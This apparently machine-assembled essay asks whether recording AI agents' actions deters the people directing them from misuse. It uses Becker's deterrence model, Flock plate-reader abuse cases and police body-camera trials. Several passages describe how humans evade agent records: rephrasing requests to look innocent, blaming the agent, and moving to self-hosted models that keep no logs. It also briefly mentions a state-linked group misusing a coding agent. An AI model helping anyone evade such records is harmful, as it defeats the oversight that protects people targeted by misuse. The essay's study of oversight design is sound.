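# Does Recording Deter Misuse When Humans Direct AI Agents?

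## How a record could restrain the person who directs an agent

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a series of actions in response to an instruction. It may read a mailbox, query a database, fill in a form and send the result without a person directing each step. The boundary between agents and ordinary software is blurry. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, describes degrees of "agenticness", meaning how far a system can pursue complex goals in complex environments with limited direct supervision. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) also treats agency as a matter of degree.

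Companies, public bodies and private individuals now let agents act for them on computers, accounts and databases, and some of the instructions they give are harmful. Because an agent works through software, whoever runs it can usually keep a detailed record of the instruction and everything that followed. People who know about the record may behave better, but no field trial appears to have tested this directly by comparing people who direct agents with and without one. The evidence has to come from related research, such as studies of police body cameras, workplace monitoring and hospital access logs, and laboratory studies of delegation.

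A telephone company employee who uses an agent for routine customer work could ask it for a customer's current address and give the name of his former partner. The agent would search the customer database, open her account, read the delivery address on a recent order, check it against a support ticket and return the address, all in under a minute. Every step would be within the permissions the company granted, because its staff look up addresses all day. Something similar happened without an agent at the British phone company EE in 2018. According to ITPro's *EE employee hacked ex-girlfriend's phone*, a customer's former partner who worked there accessed her address and bank details, and her number was moved to a different phone.

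The employee is the agent's principal, the person who instructs it. The term applies whether the agent is an AI or a human subordinate. Misuse is a principal's use of an agent for something that the law, an employer's rules or the provider's terms forbid. It does not include an agent going wrong on its own, though the two can be hard to tell apart afterwards. An agent record is a stored account of who instructed an agent, what that person asked for and what the agent did. Here it would hold the employee's login, his instruction, the database queries and the address the database returned. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends also recording the parameters of each tool call and the agent's reasoning trace, which is the text in which the model works out what to do, including plans it rejected.

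### Recording, live monitoring and blocking

Recording is easy to confuse with live monitoring and blocking. Recording keeps an account of an agent's actions for later but doesn't prevent them. In live monitoring, a person or program examines the agent's activity as it happens and can step in. Blocking makes an action impossible or makes it wait for approval. Chan and colleagues treat real-time monitoring and activity logs as separate measures. In a summary also titled *Visibility into AI Agents*, Alan Chan says one reason for wanting both is that some harmful behaviour becomes recognisable only long after it occurs.

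If the database refuses address lookups for customers without an open support ticket, the employee's motives and fears hardly matter, unless he opens a false ticket. If lookups are only recorded, he can still ask the agent for an address, and all that changes is what he expects to happen afterwards. Shavit and colleagues recommend a ledger of the agent's actions as a less burdensome alternative to human approval, which slows work down and can become a formality. They add that actions reviewed only afterwards should be easier to reverse than those that need approval. An address lookup can't be reversed, because nobody can make the employee forget what he read. For misuse of this kind, a record protects the victim only if it deters the employee beforehand or helps stop a series of lookups early.

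Detection means finding misuse that has already happened, while deterrence is restraint that comes from expecting to be caught and face consequences. A record can detect misuse well without deterring it. For example, licence-plate readers from the police camera company Flock let officers search for a car's movements, and police agencies keep logs of those searches. The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026) counted at least 50 American officers whom authorities had charged with or accused of unauthorised plate-reader use, 46 of them on Flock's system. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, has cited the use of audit logs in one such investigation as evidence that the safeguards work. That is fair evidence of detection, but if any of the accusations are true, the log failed to deter those officers, and the count leaves out any who were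 tempted but held back.

### What different principals stand to lose

The threat behind a record depends on who is typing. An employee works under a login that the employer issued, and the employer can end both the access and the job. Courts add something, often less than one might guess. The Register (2019) listed two British penalties from late 2018: £350 for a trainee secretary at a doctors' practice who snooped on health records, and £700 for a former headteacher who downloaded information about children he used to teach. Recent punishment can be heavier. A council worker opened about 490 records on relatives and families he knew, over four days, and a court gave him two months' imprisonment, suspended for a year, plus 120 hours of unpaid work and £2,000 in costs, according to the ICO's *Herefordshire employee handed suspended sentence for illegally accessing personal information* (2026).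 (The ICO is Britain's data-protection regulator.)

Officials, such as police officers, can lose all of this and their professional certification, but what they actually lose varies widely. In cases The Washington Post collected, a former California deputy received six years in prison for a stalking campaign that included plate searches, while a Florida officer received probation and a $618 fine. An Idaho sheriff resigned and faced no charges; the state's attorney general said that plate-reader misuse was not a standalone crime there. Officials are also the principals most likely to control the people who would check on them. A Georgia woman asked, "Who do you turn the chief of police in to?" after her former boyfriend, a police chief, told her that he was looking up her car.

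According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026), an AI company that identifies a customer's harmful deployment of an agent can respond with a warning, throttling, suspension or termination. With legal process, an authority can also obtain the account information. Termination is a serious loss for a business that has built its operations around one provider, but someone with a monthly subscription may be only briefly inconvenienced before opening an account elsewhere.

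The anonymous criminal starts with an account under a false or stolen name, so they lose little but time when it is closed. They can also leave recorded services altogether. Chocron and colleagues exclude agents whose models run entirely on the operator's own infrastructure, since no vendor then logs the calls, and Chan observes that leaving users to monitor themselves does nothing against intentional misuse. Moving misuse to a place, tool or method without a record is called displacement. Chocron and colleagues argue that malicious operators often stay with hosted models because those are convenient and capable, and they cite a suspected state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's Claude Code against roughly thirty targets. As freely downloadable models improve, operators give up less by switching to them. One person can also change category quickly. The telephone company's employee can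 switch to a private laptop at home, although that laptop should not have the customer database on it.

### The deterrence model

The usual way to reason about all this comes from the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds the utility of spending the same time and resources on something else. With Y for the income from the offence (psychic income included), f for the punishment in money terms and p for the probability of conviction, the expected utility is

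p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y).

For someone indifferent to risk, U is a straight line and the expression shrinks to Y − pf. Let G be the gain from misuse over the best lawful alternative, and write S for the sanction. The person then misuses the agent if

G > p × S.

S should include every unpleasant consequence, including dismissal and disgrace as well as fines. The gain G is harder to measure when the motive is jealousy, but the model applies as long as people weigh G against S somehow. An agent probably raises G, because a person can now request in one sentence a search that once took an afternoon. Delegating the act may also make it feel less wrong, because the person is further removed from it.

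In *Deterrence*, a chapter that restates a 2013 review of the evidence, the criminologist Daniel Nagin describes the certainty of punishment as a product of conditional probabilities: the probability of apprehension, of prosecution given apprehension, of conviction given prosecution, and of a sanction given conviction. For a record, p can be broken down the same way, but the steps are different. The values below are invented for illustration.

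| Step | What has to happen | Chance, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | The system writes the act into the record | 1 |
| Review | A person or program able to start a response examines that part of the record | 0.01 |
| Recognition | The reviewer sees that the act is misuse | 0.5 |
| Attribution | The organisation links the act to the particular person who caused it | 0.9 |
| Response | A sanction follows | 0.5 |

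Capture fails if the principal can decide when recording runs (activation discretion) or can edit the record afterwards. A tamper-evident log addresses the editing by letting anyone who checks it detect later changes. Capture also fails if the record has too little detail to be useful. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that shows a database call was made but includes neither the query nor the data returned.

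Even when a record contains the act, a reviewer may be unable to recognize it as misuse, because the record can lack the field needed to determine whether the act broke a rule. Nian and colleagues call such a case undecidable, and logging more of the other fields doesn't resolve it. A Wisconsin officer in The Washington Post's investigation labelled searches for his then-girlfriend's car as "welfare" checks, according to a criminal complaint. Agent records may have an advantage over ordinary access logs here, since they can contain the request in the principal's own words. But a principal who expects the record to be read will phrase the request to look innocent, for example as "check whether this customer's address is up to date".

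The employee's login identifies him, but the record may not separate his actions from the agent's. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes systems that often log an agent's call on a user's behalf exactly as they would log the user's own action. Unlike a clerk with a filing cabinet, the employee can claim that he asked for something harmless and blame the agent for the rest.

Multiplying the five values gives p = 0.00225, or about one chance in 444. If the employee values his job and reputation at £50,000, his expected loss is about £113, and he will go ahead if the address is worth more than that to him. If the company reviewed every record and changed nothing else, p would be 0.225 and his expected loss would be £11,250.

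Doubling any one factor in the product has the same effect, but some factors have more room to rise. Review can rise a hundredfold from 1%, while recognition can at most double, and perfect attribution would raise the expected loss only from £113 to £125. Software makes full review affordable, as it does for police video. Even if an automated reviewer recognised misuse only one time in five, p would be 0.09 and the expected loss £4,500. In a case reported by CNN's Mark Morales, a new tool that automatically audits logs flagged a Kentucky officer who, authorities said, had tracked his ex-girlfriend through Flock more than 2,000 times.

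Routine review is not the only way to the record. In all of the following cases somebody's suspicion came first:

- The council worker's conduct came to light after colleagues raised concerns about one referral case.
- An insurance claims adviser whose job required him to open customer records opened 1,550 of them in about seven months of 2020. According to the ICO's *Qonain Hussain* (2025), his employer began investigating after a law firm passed on complaints from customers whom a third party had contacted about their accidents.
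- A Milwaukee officer's alleged searches, nearly 180 in two months, surfaced when the targets looked up their own number plates on a public website, according to the Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests*.

If the model gives complaints an independent 5% chance of sending someone to the employee's record, on top of the 1% from routine sampling, the chance that anyone looks rises to 5.95%. Then p is about 0.0134 and the expected penalty is about £670, six times as much as before. Even that is probably too low, since a reviewer following up a complaint knows what to look for. A victim who can notice misuse and has somewhere to report it may deter more misuse than a good deal of random sampling.

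### Many acts, one instruction

Even sparse auditing would probably catch the employee if they misused the agent often and each act carried an independent risk of sanction. With a risk of p = 0.00225 per act, the chance of at least one sanction over 1,000 acts would be 1 − (1 − 0.00225)^1000, or about 89%.

This arithmetic usually fails with agents, because acts that follow from one instruction are not independent. A single request for the addresses of everyone on a list can produce 1,000 lookups, under one login and in one session. If reviewers examine 1% of sessions, there is a 1% chance that they examine his. Suppose a reviewer who sees 1,000 lookups in a row is certain to recognize the misuse. The chance of a sanction is then 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45%, which is only twice the chance for a single lookup, though the harm is a thousand times greater. Sampling individual entries would work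 better, since reviewers who examined 1% of entries should expect to see ten of his. But the chance of a sanction still could not exceed 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%, because the login either identifies him or does not, and one manager makes a single decision about whether to act.

Spreading the acts over months makes the chances of detecting each one more independent, but not fully independent, because an organisation that never audits is no more likely to check the six-hundredth search than the first. The Georgia police chief made roughly 600 logged searches for his former girlfriend and her daughter, many between midnight and 4 a.m. The searches ran for about 13 months and stopped in August 2025, the month the former girlfriend filed for a restraining order.

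### Certainty, severity and belief

In the inequality, a larger S can make up for a smaller p. The company could leave review at 1% and make the sanction a hundred times worse, and the employee should respond as he would to full review with the original sanction. Becker saw that if only the product of p and S matters, the cheapest policy is to catch almost nobody and punish those few severely, since catching people costs money.

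Yet judges and criminologists had long held that certainty deters more than severity, and Becker worked out what that belief implies. Raise p by some percentage and cut f by the same percentage, so that the expected punishment stays where it was. The offence loses appeal only if

(U(Y) − U(Y − f)) / f > U′(Y − f),

that is, if the average utility lost per pound of punishment exceeds the marginal utility at the income left after punishment. For that the utility curve has to bend upwards, which is what a preference for risk means. So within this framework, people whom certainty deters more than severity are gamblers.

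That seems an odd description of a jealous man in a call centre, though it may be true of burglars. Nagin has a simpler explanation. Much of what people fear is informal, such as censure from family and friends and the loss of social and economic standing, and it can begin with the arrest, whatever the court later decides. With a record, S also comes in stages. If £30,000 of the employee's £50,000 comes from exposure alone and £20,000 from formal penalties, the total threat comes to £180 rather than £113, because exposure needs no formal response and so has a probability of 0.0045 instead of 0.00225. Harsher formal penalties would leave £135 of that total unchanged, because it comes from exposure.

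The evidence that harsher penalties deter crime is fairly weak. Nagin describes a study of Florida offenders who faced harsher adult courts once they turned 18, but the drop in their offending was tiny and far from statistically significant. Longer sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect on homicide. California's "three strikes" law did lower arrests by about 20% among people who faced a third strike, but the cost of imprisonment likely far exceeded the benefit. In all three cases, the penalties were already heavy before they were increased. The evidence on small penalties points the other way. In a randomised trial on court-ordered fines, a credible threat of even a short stay in jail greatly increased payment. Nagin takes this to mean that certainty has to lead to something unpleasant, but not necessarily draconian. For an employee with a career at stake, S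 is probably large enough already, and the money should go into review. For a customer whose only penalty is filling in a new sign-up form, S is so close to zero that even certain detection would not deter misuse.

How far the case for certainty applies to records is less clear than summaries of the literature suggest. *Deterrence* (Nagin 2013), a version of the review written for economists, reports consistent deterrent effects from changes in police presence. In the later chapter, Nagin distinguishes between police as sentinels, who deter people by standing where a crime might occur, and police as apprehension agents, who catch offenders afterwards. Nagin considers the sentinel role the primary source of deterrence and finds only limited strong evidence for deterrence through later apprehension. Denmark provides a crude natural experiment. When German soldiers arrested its whole police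 force in September 1944, robbery rose sharply, while fraud was less affected. Looking up a former partner in a database is more like fraud than robbery, and a log that someone may read next month is more like later apprehension than a sentinel. A notice that appears as the principal types would make the log somewhat more like a sentinel.

The employee does not know p, so he decides based on his impression of it. Langley, defending Flock's approach, spoke of making sure officers know that "if you use this tool, you will be held accountable", which concerns perceived p. A 2024 review of perceptual deterrence by Tyler for the research firm NSI ranks perceived likelihood of punishment first, speed second and severity last. Nagin is more cautious about speed, which researchers have studied little and whose effect is ambiguous even in theory, since a person may prefer to get a punishment over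 with.

Criminologists disagree about whether perceived risk follows real risk. Pickett and Roche (2016), in *Arrested Development*, report that several studies had looked for a relation and none had found one. They object that prominent reviews, including Nagin's, dismissed those results on questionable methodological grounds. Kleck (2016), in *Objective Risks and Individual Perceptions of Those Risks*, agrees that a close connection is the key unstated assumption behind much recent work. The dispute concerns crime and legal punishment, which most people know little about. A company can tell its staff exactly how it reviews agent records and publicise what happened to the last offender, so the gap between real and perceived risk ought to be narrower inside an organisation. Much agent policy depends on this conjecture.

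If deterrence depends on what the principal believes, a record that nobody reads may work for a while, but the principal will eventually learn that the threat of review is a bluff. Suppose the employee thinks it equally likely that the company reviews everything (p = 0.225) and that it reviews 1% (p = 0.00225). His perceived p is about 0.114, so his expected loss is roughly £5,700 of the possible £50,000. He misuses the agent anyway, once on each of ten days, and nothing happens. By Bayes' rule, the probability he should assign to full review falls from 50% to about 7%, and his expected loss falls to around £940. Slow punishment would make the lack of consequences less informative, so he might stay nervous for longer.

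### Restraint without a sanction

Besides deterring people, a record could restrain them by making them more self-aware. A person who knows that the system is storing his words may look at his request as a stranger would, and delete it. This works even if nobody ever reads the record. If self-awareness is the main mechanism, recording should restrain people most when something reminds them of it as they type. Announcing that someone will review the records should add little, and the reminder's effect should fade as people get used to it.

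Concern for reputation can restrain a person even without a rule or a penalty, as long as someone might read the record. The employee may not want his team leader to know that he still searches for his former partner, even if the company would allow it. This restraint should depend on who can read the record and whether it names the user, so it should not affect the anonymous account holder. It should also discourage many legitimate uses. People might stop asking an agent about a medical worry or a union dispute because a manager could see the question. This is a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful activity because others observe them. Shavit and colleagues warn that monitoring may lead users to censor themselves even if its only purpose is to benefit them. A drop in the use of an agent after recording begins is therefore poor evidence that misuse has fallen.

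Feedback works by giving the principal information. A supervisor might read the record and explain that lookups without an open ticket are off limits, or the principal might read the ledger and find that the agent opened forty files when one would have done. If feedback is what restrains principals, nothing should change until the first message arrives. After that, careless and ignorant principals should improve, while those determined to misuse the agent should continue. In practice it is hard to separate feedback from deterrence, because anyone who receives a message about a record also learns that somebody is reading it.

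If recording restrains people through deterrence, restraint should increase with the amount of review they know about and be strongest among those with the most to lose. It should weaken as people learn from experience that nobody checks the records, and some misuse should move to tools that keep no record. A trial that gave one group a record without review and another a record with announced review would do much to separate deterrence from self-awareness. Researchers would have to check for spillover, in which recording also makes people in the comparison group more careful, perhaps because they work beside recorded colleagues or deal with the same supervisors. Spillover hides part of the effect, so a finding of no difference can mean that recording restrained nobody or that it restrained both groups.

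## Randomised trials of police body cameras

A police officer who wears a body camera is in much the same position as an employee who directs an AI agent. Officers hold power over other people and mostly use it out of a supervisor's sight. The camera makes a record for the employer, who knows which officer wore it and can discipline or dismiss them. During the 2010s many departments bought cameras, and several let researchers randomly assign who wore them. These trials are probably the largest experimental test of how recording affects people who hold power. *Body-worn cameras to prevent workplace aggression among ticket inspectors*, the published plan for a randomised trial, reports that studies of cameras on prison staff, probation staff and ambulance crews have typically not been randomised.

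The trials mostly measured how often officers used force and how often civilians complained about them. Neither measures misconduct directly. Much of the force police use is lawful, and departments define force differently. Many studies count handcuffing, while others count only incidents that injure or kill someone.

A camera also films the civilian, who may notice it and calm down, so the officer needs less force. Lum, Koper and colleagues (2020), in *Body‐worn cameras’ effects on police officers and citizen behavior*, point out that this makes it hard to tell whose behaviour changed, though they cite three studies in which most civilians didn't remember whether the officer had a camera. When someone has an AI agent look up a woman's address, she isn't there to notice the log, so it can restrain only the person giving the instructions. Any part of the police effect that comes from calmer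 civilians would not carry over to logging AI agents.

### From Rialto to Washington

Many researchers regard a 2012 trial in Rialto, California, as the first rigorous trial of police body cameras. Barak Ariel and colleagues randomly assigned 988 shifts, worked by 54 officers, to be with or without cameras. Williams, Weil and colleagues (2021) report in *Body-Worn Cameras in Policing* that the estimated drop in force was 52%, but that the margin of error was too wide for the result to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Officers seldom use force, so a small department produces few incidents to compare.

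In a large British police force, Henstock and Ariel randomised 430 shifts, and the odds of officers using force were half as high when they wore cameras. When an event is common, halving its odds reduces its frequency by less than half. For example, if officers used force in 40% of arrests without cameras, the odds would be 40 to 60. Halving those odds gives 20 to 60, or force in 25% of arrests.

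These early results did not hold up when Ariel and colleagues later combined ten trials, with 2,122 officers, and found no average effect on force. Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock (2017), in *Evaluating the Effects of Police Body-Worn Cameras*, note that force rose at some of the sites and fell at others, although every site used the same design, and that complaints showed no consistent pattern.

Yokum and colleagues ran a trial across Washington DC from June 2015 to December 2016. They randomly assigned 1,189 officers to wear cameras and 1,035 to go without. They published their analysis plan before seeing any data, which kept them from trying one comparison after another until something looked significant. They also checked that officers had followed the assignment. Officers assigned cameras uploaded about 665 videos a year each, compared with 14 for those in the comparison group.

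The journal version, *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras* (2019), calls the effects on force, complaints, police activity and court outcomes "very small and statistically insignificant". *Stronger Evidence for a Stronger DC*, a summary by the city government's research team, The Lab @ DC, reports "no detectable effect", which is the safer wording. Williams and colleagues estimated a 9% increase in force, with a 95% confidence interval from a 12% decrease to a 30% increase, so the trial could easily have missed a true reduction of 10%, which would matter to a police chief.

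### Officers without cameras on calls with them

Officers in Washington often went to calls together, and on nearly a third of calls some had cameras and others did not. This could cause spillover, because an officer without a camera may behave more carefully when a colleague's is recording.

Suppose that a camera reduces force by 20% whenever one is present, whoever is wearing it. Suppose also that a third of calls were attended by officers with and without cameras, a third only by officers with them, and a third only by officers without them. A camera would then be present at half of the comparison group's calls. For every 100 times officers would have used force with no cameras present, the camera group would use it 80 times and the comparison group 90 times. The trial would show a fall of 11%, from 90 to 80, which is little more than half the real effect. By the same arithmetic, Washington's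 interval, which stops at a 12% fall, is compatible with a real fall of up to about 21%.

In trials that randomise by shift, such as Rialto's, the same officers work some shifts with a camera and others without one. Any habits they form while recorded can therefore carry over into the comparison shifts.

A 2016 trial in Boston randomised twice to measure whether the effect of cameras spilled over to officers without them. Anthony Braga and colleagues matched ten police districts into five pairs and randomly chose one district in each pair to receive cameras. Within the chosen districts, they randomly assigned cameras to 140 officers and left 141 without. Officers in the other five districts, where nobody had cameras, formed a second comparison group. According to Williams and colleagues, officers with cameras drew 50% fewer complaints than officers without cameras in the same districts. Those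 officers without cameras drew 38.3% fewer complaints than officers in the camera-free districts.

Together, the two figures mean that for every 100 complaints in a camera-free district, officers who worked near cameras but didn't wear them drew about 62, and officers who wore them drew about 31. A trial confined to the camera districts would have reported a 50% reduction, when the full reduction was closer to 69%. But the comparison between districts uses only five pairs, so a change of commander in one or two of them could alter the result considerably.

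Williams and colleagues conclude that when a trial with spillover finds a reduction, the figure is probably an underestimate. That conclusion assumes that officers without cameras become more careful. They might instead handle any use of force so that a colleague wearing a camera can stay out of it. This displacement within a single call would make cameras look more effective than they are.

Randomising whole precincts avoids most of this. In New York, Braga and colleagues grouped 40 high-complaint precincts into pairs and gave cameras to one precinct in each pair. The trial included 3,889 officers, making it the largest of the trials. Complaints fell by 21.1%. Use of force rose by an estimated 1.9%, with an interval from a 26% decrease to a 40% increase.

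New York's interval is wider than Washington's, even though New York had more officers. Officers in one precinct share a commander and a neighbourhood, so the trial's effective sample size is closer to 40 than to 3,889. A company testing agent records would also have to choose between randomising individuals and randomising offices. If it randomised individuals, colleagues in one office would soon learn whose agents kept records and might all become careful. Randomising whole offices would require many offices.

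### Santa Catarina

The strongest evidence that cameras reduce force comes from Santa Catarina, a state in southern Brazil. In *Monitoring Technology*, Barbosa, Fetzer and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned cameras to 150 officers in five police precincts and none to another 295, for about three months from September 2018. They compared dispatches rather than officers, counting a dispatch as treated if at least one officer on it had been assigned a camera. Officers usually went out in groups of two or more, so assigning cameras to a third of them treated about 58% of dispatches. Dispatchers did not know who had cameras, so they couldn't steer those officers towards easier calls.

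Officers used force in 0.69% of dispatches without a camera and 0.26% of those with one, a reduction of 61.2%. The main analysis covered 13,274 dispatches, which implies only roughly 40 uses of force without a camera and 20 with one. The standard error Barbosa and colleagues report implies a 95% confidence interval for the reduction of about 17% to 100%.

Officers reported their own use of force, which would be a serious weakness if cameras made them hide more. Barbosa and colleagues argue that cameras should have the opposite effect, because an officer on film has more reason to report honestly. Officers did change other parts of their paperwork, recording domestic violence 69% more often when a camera was present.

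The officers switched their cameras on in only 24% of camera dispatches, although the rules required them to record nearly every interaction with the public. If only about half of those dispatches involved an interaction, as the incomplete reports suggest, officers still recorded fewer than half of the interactions. A 61% fall in force is hard to explain if officers showed restraint only when they were being recorded. Perhaps they recorded the tense encounters and skipped the dull ones, or perhaps knowing that someone could start recording was enough to restrain them.

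The trial also included two randomly chosen days a week when nobody was supposed to wear a camera. The effect on force disappeared on those days, so officers do not seem to have learned restraint that lasted without the camera. However, a moderate lasting effect could have gone unnoticed in only about 4,400 dispatches.

Barbosa and colleagues think earlier trials found little because their designs were too coarse, and they tested this by reanalysing their own data as if from a coarser trial. When they compared camera officers with other officers, ignoring who had gone out with whom, the 61.2% reduction shrank to 26.5%. When they compared ordinary days with camera-free days, as a shift-by-shift trial would, it shrank to around 16% and was no longer statistically significant. In an earlier version of the paper, Barbosa, Fetzer and colleagues (2021) also pooled each officer's results over the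 whole period, much as the Washington researchers had. The effect shrank again, and its margin of error included Washington's estimate of nearly zero.

This shows that a coarse design can hide a large effect, but shared dispatches don't explain all of the shrinkage. In a randomly formed pair, an officer without a camera would have a camera-wearing partner about a third of the time. If force fell by 61% on those dispatches, the gap between the two groups of officers should still have been 40% or 50%, depending on the baseline, but it was 26.5%. Noise probably accounts for much of the rest, since there were so few incidents.

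Shared calls also cannot explain the difference between the Santa Catarina and Washington results. If cameras in Washington had reduced force by 61% wherever they were present, as in Santa Catarina, and the comparison group had encountered them on half its calls, the trial would have shown a fall of about 44%. Its interval excludes any fall greater than 12%. For a 61% reduction to fit that interval, Washington's comparison officers would have had to behave as if filmed on about nine calls in ten. The same calculation, applied to complaints, suggests that Boston's comparison officers behaved as if filmed on a little over half of their calls.

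### The pooled estimates

Three reviews have pooled many trials to reduce the effect of noise in any one of them. The broadest is *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings* (Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues, 2025), a report from the American Institutes for Research. It pools American studies of any reform meant to reduce police use of force, including training and federal oversight, and gives no separate estimate for cameras.

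| Review | What it covers | Change in force (95% interval) | Change in complaints (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lum and colleagues | 30 camera studies | −6.8% (−19.5 to +7.9) | −16.6% (−30.0 to −0.7) |
| Williams and colleagues | The same studies, plus two more | −9.6% (−21.3 to +3.8) | −16.9% (−28.2 to −3.8) |
| Jefferys and colleagues | 18 studies of police reforms, 10 of them on cameras | −11% (−25 to +5) | −18% (−39 to +12) |

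The results in the three rows agree closely, but they are not independent, because Williams and colleagues started from Lum's dataset and Jefferys and colleagues drew on several of the same trials. None of the three includes Santa Catarina.

Williams and colleagues added two studies, the New York trial and a non-randomised study by Taeho Kim. Kim gathered data from 2,380 American departments and mainly compared those that adopted cameras earlier with those that adopted them later. He found a 41% fall in killings by police, with an interval from 2% to 76%. Departments that adopted cameras may have made other reforms at about the same time, so this large estimate should be treated with caution. Kim's result helps to explain why the pooled estimate of the reduction in force rose from 6.8% to 9.6% even though New York, the largest of the randomised trials, found no reduction.

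The p-value for the 9.6% reduction in force is .152. If cameras had no effect on force, chance would produce an estimate at least this far from zero about one time in seven. Williams and colleagues at one point treat this as a one-in-seven chance that cameras have no effect, which doesn't follow from the p-value.

They make a stronger case that a city shouldn't wait for statistical significance. The decision should depend on how the expected benefit compares with the cost, and they estimate that cameras return $4.95 for every dollar spent, within a defensible range of $0.95 to $26.51. Most of that benefit comes from avoided force, the outcome with the least certain estimate. The same reasoning could justify keeping agent records on weak evidence that they deter misuse, provided that the misuse they might prevent is costly enough to justify the expense of storage and review.

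The averages may also overstate the effect of cameras. Departments that agree to a trial may be unusually keen to make cameras work, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge, and so may officers who agree. Jefferys and colleagues could tell that participation was voluntary in two studies, both camera trials, and in those force and complaints together fell by about 31%. Where participation was compulsory, the fall was about 8% and not significant. With only two voluntary studies, the difference could be chance. If it is real, it matters for agent records, because employers will want them to restrain people who would never have volunteered.

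### Why fewer complaints are hard to interpret

The fall in complaints is the most consistent result in these trials, but it doesn't prove that officers behaved better, because the number of complaints also depends on how many mistreated people decide to complain. Suppose that officers in a city mistreat 1,000 people a year and 10% of them complain, which gives 100 complaints. If there are 83 complaints a year after cameras arrive, officers may have mistreated 830 people, with 10% still complaining, or 1,000 people as before, with only 8.3% complaining.

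People might complain less for good or bad reasons. Someone planning a false complaint may drop it after learning that there is footage, and officers often support cameras for this reason. Someone with a genuine grievance may worry about what else the footage shows, or may not want to be on file. Lum and colleagues consider it unclear whether the fall in complaints reflects better encounters or a change in reporting. Cameras could also push complaints up, since a person who expected the officer to be believed over them now has evidence. In that case, the fall in complaints would understate the improvement in conduct.

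Yokum and colleagues separated complaints by outcome. Counting only the complaints that investigators uphold would remove some of the false ones, but the footage changes which complaints they can uphold, so that count is not a clean measure either.

Records made by officers have a similar problem. In New York, officers with cameras logged 38.8% more street stops, and reviewers were more likely to rule those stops illegal. The cameras may have led officers to stop more people, or officers may have always made such stops and now felt obliged to report them. In the second case, more honest reporting made the statistics look worse. Similarly, when an organisation starts keeping agent records, the misuse it knows about will probably rise at first, even if actual misuse is falling.

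### No effect, a small effect or different effects

A series of statistically insignificant results can mean that cameras have no effect, that their effect is too small for trials of this size to detect, or that they help in some places and not in others.

If cameras had no effect on force anywhere, chance would produce a result like Santa Catarina's in about one trial in a hundred. Researchers have run enough camera studies for one such result to be unsurprising, but Barbosa and colleagues had registered force as an outcome in advance, which makes their finding harder to dismiss. The average effect on force could still be zero, since all three pooled intervals include zero. The trials give much less support to the idea that cameras change nothing at all, given the complaint results in Boston and New York.

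A small average effect fits the pooled figures well, but no trial so far has been large enough to confirm it. Judging by the width of the interval in the Washington trial, a trial with a good chance of detecting a 10% reduction would need about 20,000 officers, roughly nine times as many as Washington's. Spillover would raise that number further. Repeating the experiment in one more city of ordinary size would therefore settle very little.

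The evidence that the effect of cameras really differs between places is suggestive. Use of force rose at some of the ten sites Ariel and colleagues studied and fell at others, and Lum and colleagues also found that results varied widely across studies. But results from noisy trials vary even when the true effect is the same everywhere. Jefferys and colleagues expected results to vary more between studies than within them, as they would if location made most of the difference, but found the opposite.

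Cameras probably had a larger effect in Santa Catarina than in Washington. After allowing for shared calls, Washington's data are compatible with a reduction of at most about 21%, and Santa Catarina's with a reduction of at least about 17%. A single true effect of around 20% would just fit both, but only if the Washington trial had greatly underestimated it and the Santa Catarina trial had greatly overestimated it.

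Together, the trials support an average reduction in force of probably between 0 and 20%, with larger reductions in some places. They rule out a halving of force as the usual result. If agent records deterred misuse about as well as cameras reduce force, most misuse would continue.

Several things could explain why Santa Catarina did better. Police had used more force in some of its neighbourhoods before the trial, so there was more to prevent, and a combined index of force, arrests and resistance fell nearly five times as much there as in other areas. Supervisors also routinely reviewed footage. Barbosa and colleagues point to similar supervision in São Paulo, where a non-randomised study also found a fall in force. Ariel and colleagues suspected that results at their sites depended on how much discretion officers had over when to record.

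## What changes when cameras cannot be switched off or footage is reviewed

Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues (2016) came to suspect that officers' discretion mattered when they re-examined the ten trials that had found no average effect on force. In *Increases in police use of force in the presence of body-worn cameras*, they grouped the sites by how closely officers had followed the recording rules. On camera shifts, officers had to record every encounter with the public from when they got out of the car, and tell people they were recording. On comparison shifts, they had to leave the cameras behind.

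Some departments told the researchers that they had let officers decide when to record. For other departments, the researchers checked the camera data and counted a breach if a camera shift had no footage or a comparison shift had a minute or more of footage.

| How officers used the cameras | Sites | Force on camera shifts, relative to comparison shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the rules on both kinds of shift | 3 | 37% lower |
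| Chose when to record on camera shifts, but left cameras off on comparison shifts | 3 | 71% higher |
| Chose when to record on both kinds of shift | 4 | No difference |

The comparison between sites appears to show that cameras restrain officers who must record every encounter but make officers more violent when they can choose what to record. This evidence is much weaker than the trials it draws on, because Ariel and colleagues randomised shifts within each site but did not randomise sites to strict or loose recording. A department that can get its officers to record every encounter can probably also get them to follow its rules on force. The three strict sites also had only 160 of the 2,122 officers. Two of them had 22 and 23 officers and reported the same population and number of shifts, so they were probably in the same city.

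The 71% increase is also hard to explain. Ariel and colleagues suggest that officers switched on their cameras when an encounter was already turning violent, and that doing so may have angered the suspect further. Late switching alone can't explain the increase, because the researchers counted force from officers' reports, whether or not it was filmed. Angrier suspects could explain it, as could more honest reporting on camera shifts. Because the researchers measured force per arrest, a drop in arrests could also explain it.

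### Rio de Janeiro

Officers in Rocinha, a favela of about 120,000 people in Rio de Janeiro, had wide discretion in practice over when to record, whatever the rules required. *Warriors and Vigilantes as Police Officers* (Magaloni, Melo and Robles, 2023) reports a study of 11,386 shifts there, with cameras randomly assigned to shifts for a year from December 2015. At first, officers switched on about 40% of the cameras at least once during a shift. By August 2016, they switched on fewer than 5%. Averaged over all the cameras, officers recorded 1.4 minutes per hour. They failed to film about half of the incidents they registered on camera shifts.

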